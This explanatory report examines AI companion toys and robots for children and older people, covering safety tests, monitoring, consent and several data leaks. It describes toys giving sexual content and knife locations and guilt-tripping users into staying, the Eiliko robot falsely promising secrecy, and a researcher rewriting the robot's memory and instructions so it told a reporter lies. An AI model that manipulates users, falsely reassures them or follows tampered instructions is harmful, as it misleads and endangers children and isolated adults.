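The robots in these experiments followed scripts that researchers had written and approved. Toys that run on language models produce new sentences for each child, so adults have to test them to find out what they might say. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first included such toys in its annual safety report in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Testers tried several toys and found that one of them, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy called Kumma, could talk at length about sex and tell users where to find knives and matches. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys.

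In the same tests, two toys at times "discouraged us from leaving when we told them we needed to go" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). An adult can easily ignore this, but a young child who thinks of the toy as a friend may feel that leaving would be unkind. *Can You Help Me* (2026) found that children trusted a robot more when it asked them for help, and felt closer to it when the request was emotional, which is some reason to think that a toy's appeals to stay work too. The experiment varied what the robot said but not its body, so it doesn't show whether a body strengthens the effect.

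PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the results for five of them.

| Toy | What testers found |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Sexually explicit answers, ten places to look for knives, and instructions for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit answers for the second year running, and where to find knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags |
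| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Curio Grok (a toy rocket) | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo (a robotic pet) | Also listened whenever it was on, and took photos unexpectedly |

Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as three. After the 2025 tests, the company said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review, but the problem returned. Kumma's improvement suggests that manufacturers can fix at least some of these faults. The panda's and the bunny's safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who tries a toy for five minutes might see nothing wrong.

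These tests show what a toy can say but not how often children hear it, because the testers were adults who deliberately raised dangerous subjects and kept pursuing them. A four-year-old is unlikely to steer a conversation towards sex but might well ask where the matches are. The toys can also introduce subjects themselves, as one did in 2025 when it brought up sexual ideas that the testers hadn't mentioned.

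The toys' bodies had little to do with what they said, because their words came from language models. A tablet app using the same model and instructions would presumably give much the same answers. R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, blames the use of models designed for adults. According to da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT, and its researchers built chatbots for AI teddy bears in 15 minutes.

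A toy's body may matter more for who uses the model and how closely adults supervise them. A three-year-old who can't type into a chat window can talk to a plush rabbit. The child could also talk to a smart speaker, but most parents don't give a child one to hold at bedtime. Parents may also worry less about something that looks like an ordinary soft toy. If so, part of the risk comes from adults' trust in a cuddly toy, which none of these tests measured.

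Even a careful child would find it hard to know where their words go when they talk to a listening toy. Ropet claims that its "Minor Mode" stops the toy from taking new photos, but the toy took photos of a researcher while the mode was on. A child can't be expected to understand a setting that doesn't do what the company says. Stored conversations can also be exposed, as chats with Eiliko robots were.

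More than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay on November 23, 2026, asking them to suspend sales of AI toys until independent tests showed that the toys were safe. The signatories had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many of them promoted for children as young as three but listed with age settings of 16 to 18. Sellers marketed one plush bunny for three-year-olds even though it could connect to ChatGPT, which has a minimum age of 13.

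Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had already withdrawn the toys PIRG flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported on December 3 that Amazon was removing many more and planned strict checks on future ones. Some campaigners want states to ban the toys altogether, according to *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (Common Dreams, 2026).

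### Children testing the toys back

Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay warns of "engendering false trust and friendship" in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Researchers who have watched children use AI toys report more mixed reactions, with children often trying to catch the toy in a mistake.

In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), children designed AI toys and then tested them. Some followed up on what the toy had just said. For example, when one toy mentioned that it was not stronger than Bowser, the video game villain, the child asked whether it was. Others told the toy something false to see whether it would accept it. At least 19 of the 68 children did this, counting only statements that anyone could check were false.

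The children testing toys seemed to react very differently from those who gave wrong answers alongside three robots, but their situations also differed. The children testing toys controlled the conversation and could treat mistakes as part of the game. Those in the line experiment had to answer last, aloud, after the three robots had agreed, while an adult wrote down the answers. The same child might mock a toy's arithmetic and later believe its explanation of a noise in the dark.

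*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes similar testing across two design sessions. Children quizzed the toys, teased them and sometimes insulted them, and the toys responded as if it were all friendly chat. One boy, called Elias in the paper, tried to get rid of a toy by repeatedly telling it to "go to pre-K", but it kept offering him stories and games. The toy may have failed to recognise that he wanted to stop, but the effect on a child is much the same as if a company had designed it to keep him talking.

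Children who teased these toys might still confide in them if they were alone with them for months. In a group, with researchers present, children have an audience for their jokes and little reason to reveal anything private. The sessions also weren't designed to compare the toys with a tablet or a speaker, and children like to tease voice assistants too.

### When the company behind a robot closes

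Some children have already lost a robot after a long relationship with it. The American company Embodied made Moxie, a robot companion that cost about $800 and was meant to help children practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and warned owners that Moxie would stop working, because the robot needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. Parents posted videos of children crying at the news.

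Those videos show that some children had become strongly attached, but not how many, because parents whose children weren't upset had no reason to film them. The attachment isn't necessarily evidence that Moxie was harming children before the closure, and it may have helped some of the same children. They were distressed because the company failed, which had nothing to do with whether the robot gave good advice or kept secrets. The same could happen with any toy that relies on a company's servers, however carefully the company has designed its conversations.

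Adults who talked to Pepper by video also missed it when their study ended, but they had known from the start that it would. A young child is less likely to understand that a robot friend can depend on a company's funding. Cross points out that nobody will know all the long-term effects of AI companions "until the first generation raised with them grows up".

Nobody has compared losing Moxie with losing a chatbot on a tablet, so it isn't known whether losing Moxie was worse. A child could grieve for either. An app that shuts down can quietly disappear from the screen, but Moxie's owners still had the robot in the house, and someone had to explain to the child why it wouldn't answer.

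## Older people living with companion robots

Older people often get a companion robot from a government agency, while children usually get a talking robot from a parent. Relatives, care workers or officials may then receive updates on how the older person is doing. Many of these older people live alone, and some have kept the same robot for years, whereas most experiments on embodiment last a single session. If a body makes people rely on an assistant too much or tell it too much, this seems a likely group in which to see the harm.

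### Two talking robots and who receives their reports

ElliQ looks like a small desk lamp next to a touch screen. It has no face, but its head swivels towards the user and lights up when it talks. Its maker, the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, designed it to start conversations instead of waiting for a command. In *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes an 88-year-old widower, Anthony Niemiec, whose ElliQ asks how he slept, tells him the weather and suggests a workout. ElliQ also reminds users to take their medication, places video calls and lets them play virtual bingo with other older people.

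ElliQ uses a camera and a microphone to work out when to speak. Its software also takes account of the user's habits, preferences and apparent mood, and users can share a weekly report with their doctors (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024, *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*). An app lets caregivers follow how much someone uses the robot, set goals and receive updates (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *ElliQ earns Washington state Medicaid support for smart care*).

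Hyodol is a soft doll shaped like a seven-year-old child. It holds simple conversations and reminds its owner to eat and take medicine. Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si* explains that holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds sends an emergency message to a guardian or local official. The doll also alerts a control centre after 24 hours without movement, according to Aju Korea Daily. Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* reports that relatives and social workers can follow a user's daily routine remotely.

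This doll sends an emergency signal when someone holds its hand, which is a slightly odd design. Jung and Kim found in *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* that the doll's childlike form invites people to hug and dress it, so they may sometimes set off the alarm by holding its hand out of affection.

| | ElliQ | Hyodol |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Lamp-like head beside a touch screen | Soft doll resembling a child |
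| Sensors | Camera and microphone | Seven sensors (2021 model), including touch |
| Who can receive information | Caregivers, doctors, the company and its research partners | Relatives, social workers, local officials and a control centre |
| In use in 2026 | Thousands of US homes | About 14,500 dolls in South Korea |

New York State's Office for the Aging had placed about 750 of its roughly 900 ElliQ units by March 2026, according to Hoodline (2026). The office's average client is a woman of 83 with a low income and four to ten chronic conditions (Fortune, 2023). Washington State's Medicaid programme, which is public health insurance for people with low incomes, now pays for ElliQ as part of care at home (Fierce Healthcare, *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*).

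The figure for Hyodol comes from Gulf News' *South Korea saw 3,920 lonely deaths in 2024* and includes dolls that individuals own, but *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, gives about 500 dolls across 185 local governments. That is fewer than three per government, so it is probably a mistake or a count of something narrower.

### What "95%" means

NYSOFA (2023), the New York agency, announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" among people with an ElliQ. *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Sealy Center on Aging, 2026) cites ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, for a different claim, that 95% of participants reported decreased loneliness. The second claim would be true if 95 out of 100 participants felt only slightly less lonely, which would be far less than a 95% reduction in loneliness.

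Broadbent and colleagues trace the New York figure to a sample of 107 older adults who had owned the robot for at least 30 days. They also report a larger, overlapping survey of people in 15 programmes in the United States and Canada. Of the 278 users approached, 173 answered. Of those, 80% said they felt less lonely in the robot's company, 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better than before it arrived, and 56% thought it helped them connect with others.

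These encouraging answers are probably too favourable. People who answered the survey had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share of people who did would drop from 80% to about 50%. The true share is presumably between the two. The 30-day minimum also leaves out anyone who stopped using the robot in the first month.

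ElliQ itself asked its users the questions, which may have made their answers kinder. Heyselaar found no such politeness towards desktop computers, but these respondents had been registered with ElliQ for more than nine months on average, and many users in its earlier trials considered it a friend. They might well be reluctant to tell it that it hadn't helped.

The bigger problem is that the survey had no comparison group. Some people get a companion robot at a particularly bad time, such as after a bereavement, and would have felt better several months later anyway. Broadbent and colleagues, who include the company's chief executive, say randomised trials are needed to find out whether ElliQ works better than other ways of reducing loneliness.

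Politeness is less likely to distort usage figures, since software can count interactions. Hoodline cites state data in which active users interacted with ElliQ about 37 times a day for roughly 23 minutes in total, or about 37 seconds each time. People evidently use the robot regularly, but most of these exchanges are probably closer to a medication reminder than to a long personal disclosure.

In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks in an independent study. The researchers want to learn how people use the robot and what doesn't fit into their day. Participants should answer more frankly than they would in a survey given by the robot, but the study would also need a comparison group without ElliQ to find out whether it reduces loneliness.

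*Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026) analysed qualitative data from older people who live alone and use the Hyodol doll. It identified emotional warmth and attachment as one of the ways they treat the doll like a person. This kind of study can explain why someone grows attached to a doll, but it can't measure how much the doll reduces loneliness or how often attachment causes harm.

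### Comfort from a robot that can't talk

Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, responds to people but can't converse with them. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a therapeutic robot for reducing anxiety without drugs in older people with dementia, often in care homes. *Finding ikigai* notes that people have used it as a companion and to help them socialise with each other.

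Broadbent and colleagues say that Paro and similar robot pets ease loneliness, and cite a review of randomised trials of social robots for older people. Unlike the New York figures, the review provides controlled evidence for social robots as a group. That evidence doesn't carry over to ElliQ, because a soft robot animal and a talking robot shaped like a lamp could help for different reasons. People can stroke Paro, and touch may explain some of the disagreement between experiments on physical presence.

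*Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* cites reports from the COVID-19 pandemic in which older people at home and in nursing homes said robotic pets reduced their loneliness. A trial that compares such a pet with ordinary care measures the effect of everything that comes with the robot, including the attention of whoever brings it. Comparing a working robot with the same one switched off is more informative, because both groups then have something soft to hold.

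A robot like Paro can comfort people without understanding or storing what they say, which matters for their privacy. If people value a companion robot partly for its warmth and weight, a manufacturer could provide those without a camera.

### ElliQ without the lamp

ElliQ has a touch screen as well as a moving head. Residents use the screen for bingo, video calls and pictures of the Grand Canyon, any of which might make someone less lonely. The survey can't separate their effect from that of the moving head, and none of the ElliQ figures above come from a comparison with a tablet or a smart speaker.

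A fair test of the body's effect would give one group ElliQ and another group the same screen, voice and software without the lamp-like body. Both versions would need to start conversations, because a speaker that waits for a command differs from ElliQ in more than its body. The healthcare research in which people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's gives some reason to expect a difference, but following instructions during a study is very different from living with the device for a year.

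Korea would be a good place for such a trial, since care services there already use both AI speakers and care robots. Kang (2023), in *A study on community care using AI technology*, describes both as ways to relieve loneliness and a lack of conversation. Broadbent and colleagues also think that virtual humans running on language models could help with loneliness, though they want more research first, so even their paper, which was co-written by a robot company, leaves open whether a physical body is necessary.

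Users describe their robots as a presence. Niemiec felt like "a dummy" at first, but came to feel that somebody was living with him. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone near Seoul, told TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* that Hyodol was better than her daughter because it was "right next to me". A smart speaker could also sit next to her, but she couldn't hold it on her lap as she can Hyodol.

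### Reliance, attachment and the harms people expect

Researchers have measured little harm to older users. The best-documented problem is irritation. Some ElliQ users were surprised or annoyed when it spoke unprompted, and Niemiec sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found this behaviour intrusive or patronising, or felt that it threatened their independence.

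Researchers have mostly predicted more serious harms rather than measured them. *Finding ikigai* lists a loss of control, less human contact and declining privacy. Kim (2021), in *Cases and Issues in Caring for Older Adults Using AI/Robots*, worries about damage to human closeness and misuse of personal data. The lack of measured cases is only weak reassurance, because the ElliQ survey covered loneliness, health, cognition, mood and quality of life, and so would have missed most cases of people becoming dependent on the robot or regretting what they told it.

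There is better evidence that people rely on the robot at all. The code of ethics of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, reproduced by Berlinger and colleagues, states that users often trust and follow ElliQ's unprompted recommendations. Whether this is over-reliance depends on the recommendation. Following a suggestion to stretch is fine for most people, but following a wrong reminder about heart medication could be dangerous, particularly for someone who takes several drugs. The company presents ElliQ as a consumer device that doesn't diagnose or treat anything, but a user who hears medication reminders from it every morning may not keep that in mind.

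Broadbent and colleagues report no case of anyone following mistaken health advice from ElliQ, but their survey wasn't designed to find one. Such cases are plausible, because people in experiments have followed a robot they had just seen fail. However, someone who has owned a robot for four years has had far more chances than those participants to learn when it gets things wrong.

The company's way of judging trust also makes over-reliance harder to spot. Broadbent and colleagues write that trust can be classified by how often, how consistently and in how many ways someone uses ElliQ, and by how deep their conversations are. In this report, those are measures of use and self-disclosure, not trust. By those measures, a lonely person who talks to the robot all afternoon would count as trusting it deeply, even if they think it is rather stupid.

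Attachment to companion robots is easier to find than dependence on them. In a Korea Herald report carried by Dawn, none of the Korean users described their robots as machines or dolls, preferring "human" or "family". One user, Bang, says she prefers her doll to people, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). But the doll may not have replaced any human contact, because her daughter already lived far away and Bang had been isolated and depressed for a long time before it arrived.

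Hyodol's script is harder to defend. Its founder, Kim Ji-hee, wanted a grandchild-like companion that would love its users unconditionally. When the user comes home, the doll says "I waited for you all day" and asks to come along next time, as Malay Mail (2026) reports. Many users probably find this touching, but it is uncomfortably similar to how the AI toys discouraged testers from leaving. Older people who live alone, in particular, ought to go out without feeling guilty, though nobody has shown that the line keeps anyone at home.

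ElliQ's designers have tried to prevent this kind of dependence. Their code limits how often the robot approaches the user each day and has it encourage contact with other people, such as by suggesting a phone call to a relative. Berlinger and colleagues, who include two people from the company, analysed documents rather than users, so their paper is good evidence of what the company intends but not of whether the limits work. They note that long-term datasets on older people's use of AI tools do not yet exist.

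Human contact could also fall because relatives call or visit less. A son who sees on an app that his mother played bingo and took her tablets may feel less need to ring her. He would then be relying too much on the robot, and asking his mother how much she trusts it wouldn't reveal that. Researchers could check for this by counting visits and calls before and after a robot arrives, including calls that don't go through the robot.

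Losing the robot is another foreseeable harm. Adults who talked to Pepper ten times by video missed it afterwards, and older people who live with a companion robot see it every day. A free ElliQ may depend on an agency's budget, and without a programme it costs $250 plus at least $40 a month. Washington has decided to pay through Medicaid, so a sudden loss is less likely there than in a short pilot. If participants in the Texas study return their robots after eight weeks, asking them how they feel a month later could help to measure the effect.

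### Consent when memory fails

To consent to a device that records, a person has to understand what it records and who will receive the information, remember this long enough to weigh it up, and express a choice. Someone with dementia might manage this in the morning but not in the evening. They might also be able to decide whether they want a robot on the table, but not whether a company should keep their conversations.

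Valid consent can lose its meaning when a person forgets what they agreed to. Suppose a woman with dementia agrees on Monday to have a robot with a microphone, and by Thursday has forgotten about the microphone. If she then tells the robot about a family quarrel over her will, she does so thinking it is an ordinary object or a grandchild. A doll may make this more likely than a tablet would, because it looks less like recording equipment. This harm is a prediction, and testing it would mean asking people with dementia, over several weeks, what they think the device does with what they say.

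ElliQ's makers designed it for older people who live alone, and Berlinger and colleagues contrast these users with the people with dementia for whom Paro was made. In practice, the two groups aren't clearly separate. *Finding ikigai* describes ElliQ as connecting people with dementia to family and friends. Broadbent and colleagues say a typical user must be able to speak, hear and touch a screen, but don't mention memory. A person whose memory is good when the robot arrives may also develop dementia during years of use, without anyone revisiting their consent.

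Intuition Robotics promises to share data only with "explicit and specific permission" and to make sure that users truly understand what they agree to. That is a higher standard than Broadbent and colleagues describe in their own research, where the privacy policy and terms of service included consent to share data with partners. The code has changed since, and practice may have too. Few people of any age read terms of service, and it is very hard to make sure that someone truly understands what they agree to if they won't remember the explanation.

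Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that users can ask ElliQ to forget details or ask the company to delete their data. The company also says that it encrypts information and will never sell it. Unlike encryption, which protects everyone equally, the right to delete only helps people who remember what they said. Deleting conversations by default would be safer for users with memory loss.

When a user can't decide, relatives often decide for them. They usually mean well, but they may also want the information themselves. The company discussed whether a caregiver who pays for the robot should have a claim on its data, and decided to require the user's consent. The user must also agree before any goal a caregiver suggests takes effect. These rules are sensible for someone who can still refuse. But if a daughter consents on her mother's behalf to have reports sent to herself, the consent rule no longer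 protects the mother from her.

A robot in a care home's lounge will also collect data about other residents, staff and visitors, and one resident's family can't consent for all of them. The home has its own interest in saving staff time. Residents who can no longer explain an objection may still show one by turning the robot to the wall or leaving the room, and staff could treat that as a refusal even when the consent forms have been signed.

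### When the alternative is nobody

Defenders of these robots reply that critics compare them with a loving family, when the alternative is often being alone. MedCity News' *How an AI robot can help seniors battle loneliness* (2022) reports that about one in four Americans aged 65 and over is socially isolated, that many have no family or friends nearby, and that there are too few professional carers. The argument is strong for somebody like Bang, whose life would probably be worse if a rule took away her doll to protect her from attachment.

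It is a weaker argument for a public agency deciding what to buy, because the agency has alternatives such as a weekly call from a volunteer or a tablet with the same bingo games. ElliQ costs $40 a month, which would probably buy no more than an hour or two of a care worker's time. The robot may therefore still be good value, but only a trial against those alternatives could show whether it is.

Defenders also argue that monitoring can save lives. In South Korea, the annual number of "lonely deaths", in which people die alone and go undiscovered, rose from 3,378 in 2021 to 3,920 in 2024. National totals can't show whether the dolls prevented any. An alert after 24 hours without movement would help find someone who might otherwise lie undiscovered for a week, but it could come too late for someone who has had a stroke. ElliQ can notify a caregiver sooner if the user tells it they feel unwell.

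The safety argument justifies some kinds of monitoring better than others. A motion sensor can detect that nobody has moved since yesterday, and a person can call for help with a button, without any record of what an 82-year-old told a doll about her daughter.

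## The exposure of private conversations with Eiliko robots

Records of what people tell a robot can also reach strangers. In October 2026, The Verge reported that a security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could read 13 million conversations between people and their Eiliko robots. Eiliko, made by Energize Lab, is a talking companion small enough to clip to a bag, and it reacts to touch, voice and mood, according to Notebookcheck's *Eiliko*. It connects to the internet over Wi-Fi and uses a language model to reply.

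Azdoufal's access seemed to cover every active Eiliko, about 68,000 robots, with the largest share of the data coming from the US. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises The Verge's investigation, adds that more than 31,000 profiles belonged to children. A family may have set up several profiles on one robot, so children didn't necessarily own nearly half of the robots. It is also unclear how much people had said. The average was about 190 conversations per robot, which could be half a year of daily chats or, if the system counted each exchange separately, a few long afternoons of talking.

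### What the servers held

Besides transcripts, the servers held users' email addresses, internet addresses and profiles. Software had compiled the profiles from the conversations, recording names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and hardworking, but also as someone who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated".

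The software also made notes when children complained to the robot about loneliness, a bad day or trouble at school, Bliźniuk (2026) writes in *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność*, a report for a Polish technology site.

Photographs of children and short audio recordings were stored at web addresses that anyone could open. The photographs came from versions of the robot with a camera, such as one of Eiliko's larger related models, so they provide little evidence of what a keychain-sized robot collects. Some recordings were brief commands to the robots, and a longer one had a baby crying in the background.

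Energize Lab had said in its documents that it encrypted voice recordings, sent them to outside providers such as Alibaba Cloud, and deleted them as soon as the task was done. A company could technically keep a promise to delete recordings while storing the transcripts, which are just as revealing and much easier to search. But the audio files suggest that Energize Lab didn't delete all of the recordings either, and Bliźniuk reports that the data was stored on the servers as plain text.

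### Profiles of things people may never have said

The experiments on self-disclosure measure what people say, while a profile can also contain what software infers from it. Suppose a woman mentions to her robot over several weeks that she ate alone, that her sister hasn't rung and that the weekend was long. A judge would probably rate each remark low for intimacy, but software that reads them together can conclude that she is isolated and store that next to her email address.

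The Glasgow experiments, in which people said no more to a robot than to a smart speaker, are therefore less reassuring about privacy. A device that draws conclusions from people's words can expose more about them than one that doesn't, even if they say the same amount to both. Those conclusions may also be wrong, and someone whom the software has labelled as distrustful of her family can't correct the label if she doesn't know it exists.

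Companies have a reason to build such profiles, because a robot that remembers its owner is a better companion. Many students in the two-week therapy trial wanted the robot to remember them. But a summary of someone's troubles, stored for the robot's use, would also be useful to an intruder.

It had also made the summaries and conversations easy to search. Azdoufal typed "suicide" into the database and found passages in which users had asked about death. A scammer or blackmailer could use a search like this to find the people in most distress within minutes, without reading all 13 million conversations.

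### "Your secrets are safe with me"

LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names The Verge's reporter as Sean Hollister. Hollister bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When Hollister asked whether it ever told anyone else what it heard, the robot replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Within minutes, Azdoufal had a complete transcript of the conversation.

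The test shows that people who unboxed a new robot that summer were exposed from the first day, so Azdoufal had not merely found an old backup.

The robot's reply was false, though probably nobody at Energize Lab wrote it. Language models tend to produce answers that fit the conversation, and a warm reassurance fits when the owner of a cute robot asks it about secrets. The model presumably had no information about how well the company protected its servers. Users who were concerned enough to ask the robot about privacy would have become less careful after hearing its answer.

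Some of the children in the Mississippi bullying interviews assumed that a robot would protect their privacy, although nobody had told them so. Eiliko's owners could get that assurance from the robot itself, though a chat window running on the same model might well have given it too. People may find the promise more believable when it comes from a small white robot with big bright eyes, but The Verge's test can't show whether they do, because it involved one reporter who already knew about the security problem.

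Azdoufal and the journalists wrote to more than ten of Energize Lab's email addresses and contacted its employees on LinkedIn. By October 19, according to Bliźniuk, the company had neither answered them nor published a statement.

### Changing what the robot said

Azdoufal could write to the system as well as read from it. In a demonstration described by TechSpot, Azdoufal changed the stored memory of Hollister's robot and the instructions behind its replies. The robot then called Hollister Martha, falsely said that a car crash had killed both of Hollister's parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. When Hollister mentioned a teacher who disagreed, it answered, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat, I verified it myself".

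Some of the robot's safeguards still worked. It warned against getting into a stranger's car, and when the reporter asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. But in a later test, it gave the reporter sexually explicit and coercive commands. The safeguards evidently blocked some bad answers but did not stop an outsider from rewriting others.

Azdoufal said an attacker could do the same to the whole fleet at once. The claim went untested because testing it would have frightened thousands of children.

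The reporter knew the robot had been hijacked, so the demonstration shows what a hijacked robot can say but not whether a child would believe it. A child might, since children who judged the length of lines alongside three robots often repeated the robots' obvious mistakes. An attacker who had read a child's profile would also know which lies to tell, and could make a story about a car accident much more convincing by including the right names.

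| Step | What the investigation showed | What was possible but not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The robots sent speech to the company's servers, including some background sound | The robots regularly recorded people who weren't talking to them |
| Inference | Software wrote profiles of users' traits and feelings | Someone used the profiles to choose or persuade a victim |
| Storage | The servers kept transcripts, photographs and some audio | The company kept data that users had asked it to delete |
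| Exposure | Azdoufal read and searched the conversations | Other outsiders had already copied them |
| Manipulation | Azdoufal changed what one robot said | An attacker changed what all 68,000 said |
| Harm | Users lost control over who could read their conversations | Scams, blackmail, frightened children, bad advice to someone in distress |

The last row depends on what counts as harm. On a narrow view, the exposure harms nobody until a scammer calls them. But most people who had asked a robot about death would feel wronged if they learned that a stranger had read the conversation, even if the stranger was trying to help. They might also stop confiding in anything, which would be a loss if talking had helped them.

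Trust may have led some owners to tell Eiliko more, leaving more data on the servers that could leak. But the potential harm to each owner depended on what they had said and what the software had derived from it, regardless of whether they saw Eiliko as a friend or a silly gadget.

### Two toys with smaller leaks

In January 2026, a neighbour who had ordered two AI toys from a company called Bondu asked the security researcher Joseph Thacker whether they were safe. As Thacker (2026), in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, recounts, the first signs were good. The toys were expensive, and the company's website had a section on safety and mentioned two certifications. Then a friend of Thacker's found that people outside the company could get into the console its staff used to run the toys. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, but this is probably a slip, since the toys used GPT-5, which came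 out later that year.)

The console gave access to every conversation children had had with Bondu toys, tens of thousands of sessions. It also held the children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, their relatives' names, and the goals their parents had set for them. As far as Thacker could tell, the company's privacy policy disclosed what it collected, so a parent who had read it in full might have been surprised only by who could see the data.

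Bondu took the console offline ten minutes after its chief executive received the details of the report, and fixed the other faults by the next day. Its access logs showed that only the researchers had got in. Energize Lab stayed silent, so Eiliko's owners had no such assurance.

Bondu had also made some safer choices beforehand, such as deleting audio automatically after a set period. The researchers found no way to listen through the microphone or change what a toy said during a live session. However, they could have updated the toys' built-in software from the console, so it is unclear how much more a determined attacker could have done.

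Thacker also points out that everyone at Bondu shared the customer support work, so all staff could read what children had told their toys. A parent who thinks a child's conversations with a stuffed animal are private would therefore be wrong even if the company had perfect defences against outsiders.

The exposure at Miko, which makes a robot for children, was narrower. Staff for US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal tested a Miko 3 and found what appeared to be all of the robot's spoken replies open to the public, going back to December 2025. Thousands of discussions, if not tens of thousands, were affected, according to the letter to Miko from the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026). The company took the files down after receiving the letter, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*.

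Only the robot's half of each conversation was public, but its replies often included names and details from the conversation, according to the senators' announcement. A reply like "I'm sorry your dad shouted at you, Ben" (an invented example) reveals most of what the child said. When a robot repeats what it heard to show that it has listened, it creates a second copy of what the person disclosed.

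The senators also asked Miko why its privacy policy allowed it to collect data on users' "emotional states" and to keep biometric data for up to three years after a customer last used the product. The policy doesn't prove that Miko does either, but it suggests that Miko, like Energize Lab, has an interest in how children feel.

### A vacuum cleaner and a robot butler

Azdoufal, an engineer, had made a similar discovery by accident in February 2026. While trying to steer a new DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, he gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls the result "a global surveillance network".

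The vacuum cleaner is a useful comparison because it has no face and doesn't ask personal questions, so its owners needn't have trusted it as a companion or told it anything. The privacy risk came from putting a connected machine with sensors in the home and letting it drive around.

A July 2026 episode of Kim Komando's radio show, *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger*, warned that a household robot might come with a human operator looking through its cameras, and that the fine print allowed this. The operator's view is part of the service, so better security wouldn't prevent it. The operator might have a sensible reason to watch, such as helping the robot when it gets stuck, but would still see whatever was in the camera's view.

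Such a robot is a commercial version of a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls the machine, except that nobody explains this to the owner afterwards. Owners who have read the fine print may watch what they say in front of the robot, as people did with the virtual interviewer Ellie when they believed a person was in control. Those who haven't read it may behave as if nobody were there, and could be badly embarrassed as a result. A company that wants its customers to relax therefore has an incentive to mention the operator only in the fine print.

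People could also listen through a smart speaker or an app, but neither can follow someone into another room. A robot that tidies up has to see the unmade bed, the pill bottles and anyone getting dressed, and an owner who keeps it in the kitchen gives up much of what they paid for.

### Selling chats instead of leaking them

Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, shows how private conversations can pass to someone else even when no robot or intruder is involved. The company, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, the same week as the first reports about Eiliko. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

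Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

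Before a sale, officials can object, a court has to approve the deal, and the parties can exclude children's data. Eiliko's owners had none of these protections before the leak. But encryption doesn't protect conversations from a buyer, who also gets the keys. The buyer can keep the conversations for years and has a business reason to use them, whereas Azdoufal wanted the problem fixed.

Adults who confided in a character under the old company's terms now have to hope that the new owner will be as careful, or delete what they can. People who talk to robots could face the same choice. When a robot company closes, as Moxie's maker did, stored conversations might be among the few things it has left to sell.

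Character.AI's characters have no physical bodies, yet people told them enough for 42 attorneys general to intervene. A company can therefore build up a large store of private conversations without giving its AI a body. A body might still lead people to disclose more, but testing that would require comparing what similar people told a robot and an app running on the same model. Neither the Eiliko leak nor the Character.AI sale provides that comparison.

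### What Eiliko's body added

Eiliko's body contributed little or nothing to the later steps. Software can infer loneliness from typed messages as easily as from speech, and a careless company can leave either on an open server. Privacy problems can also come from a toy's phone app rather than the toy itself. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reports that AI toys' companion apps track users and collect personal data on parents' phones.

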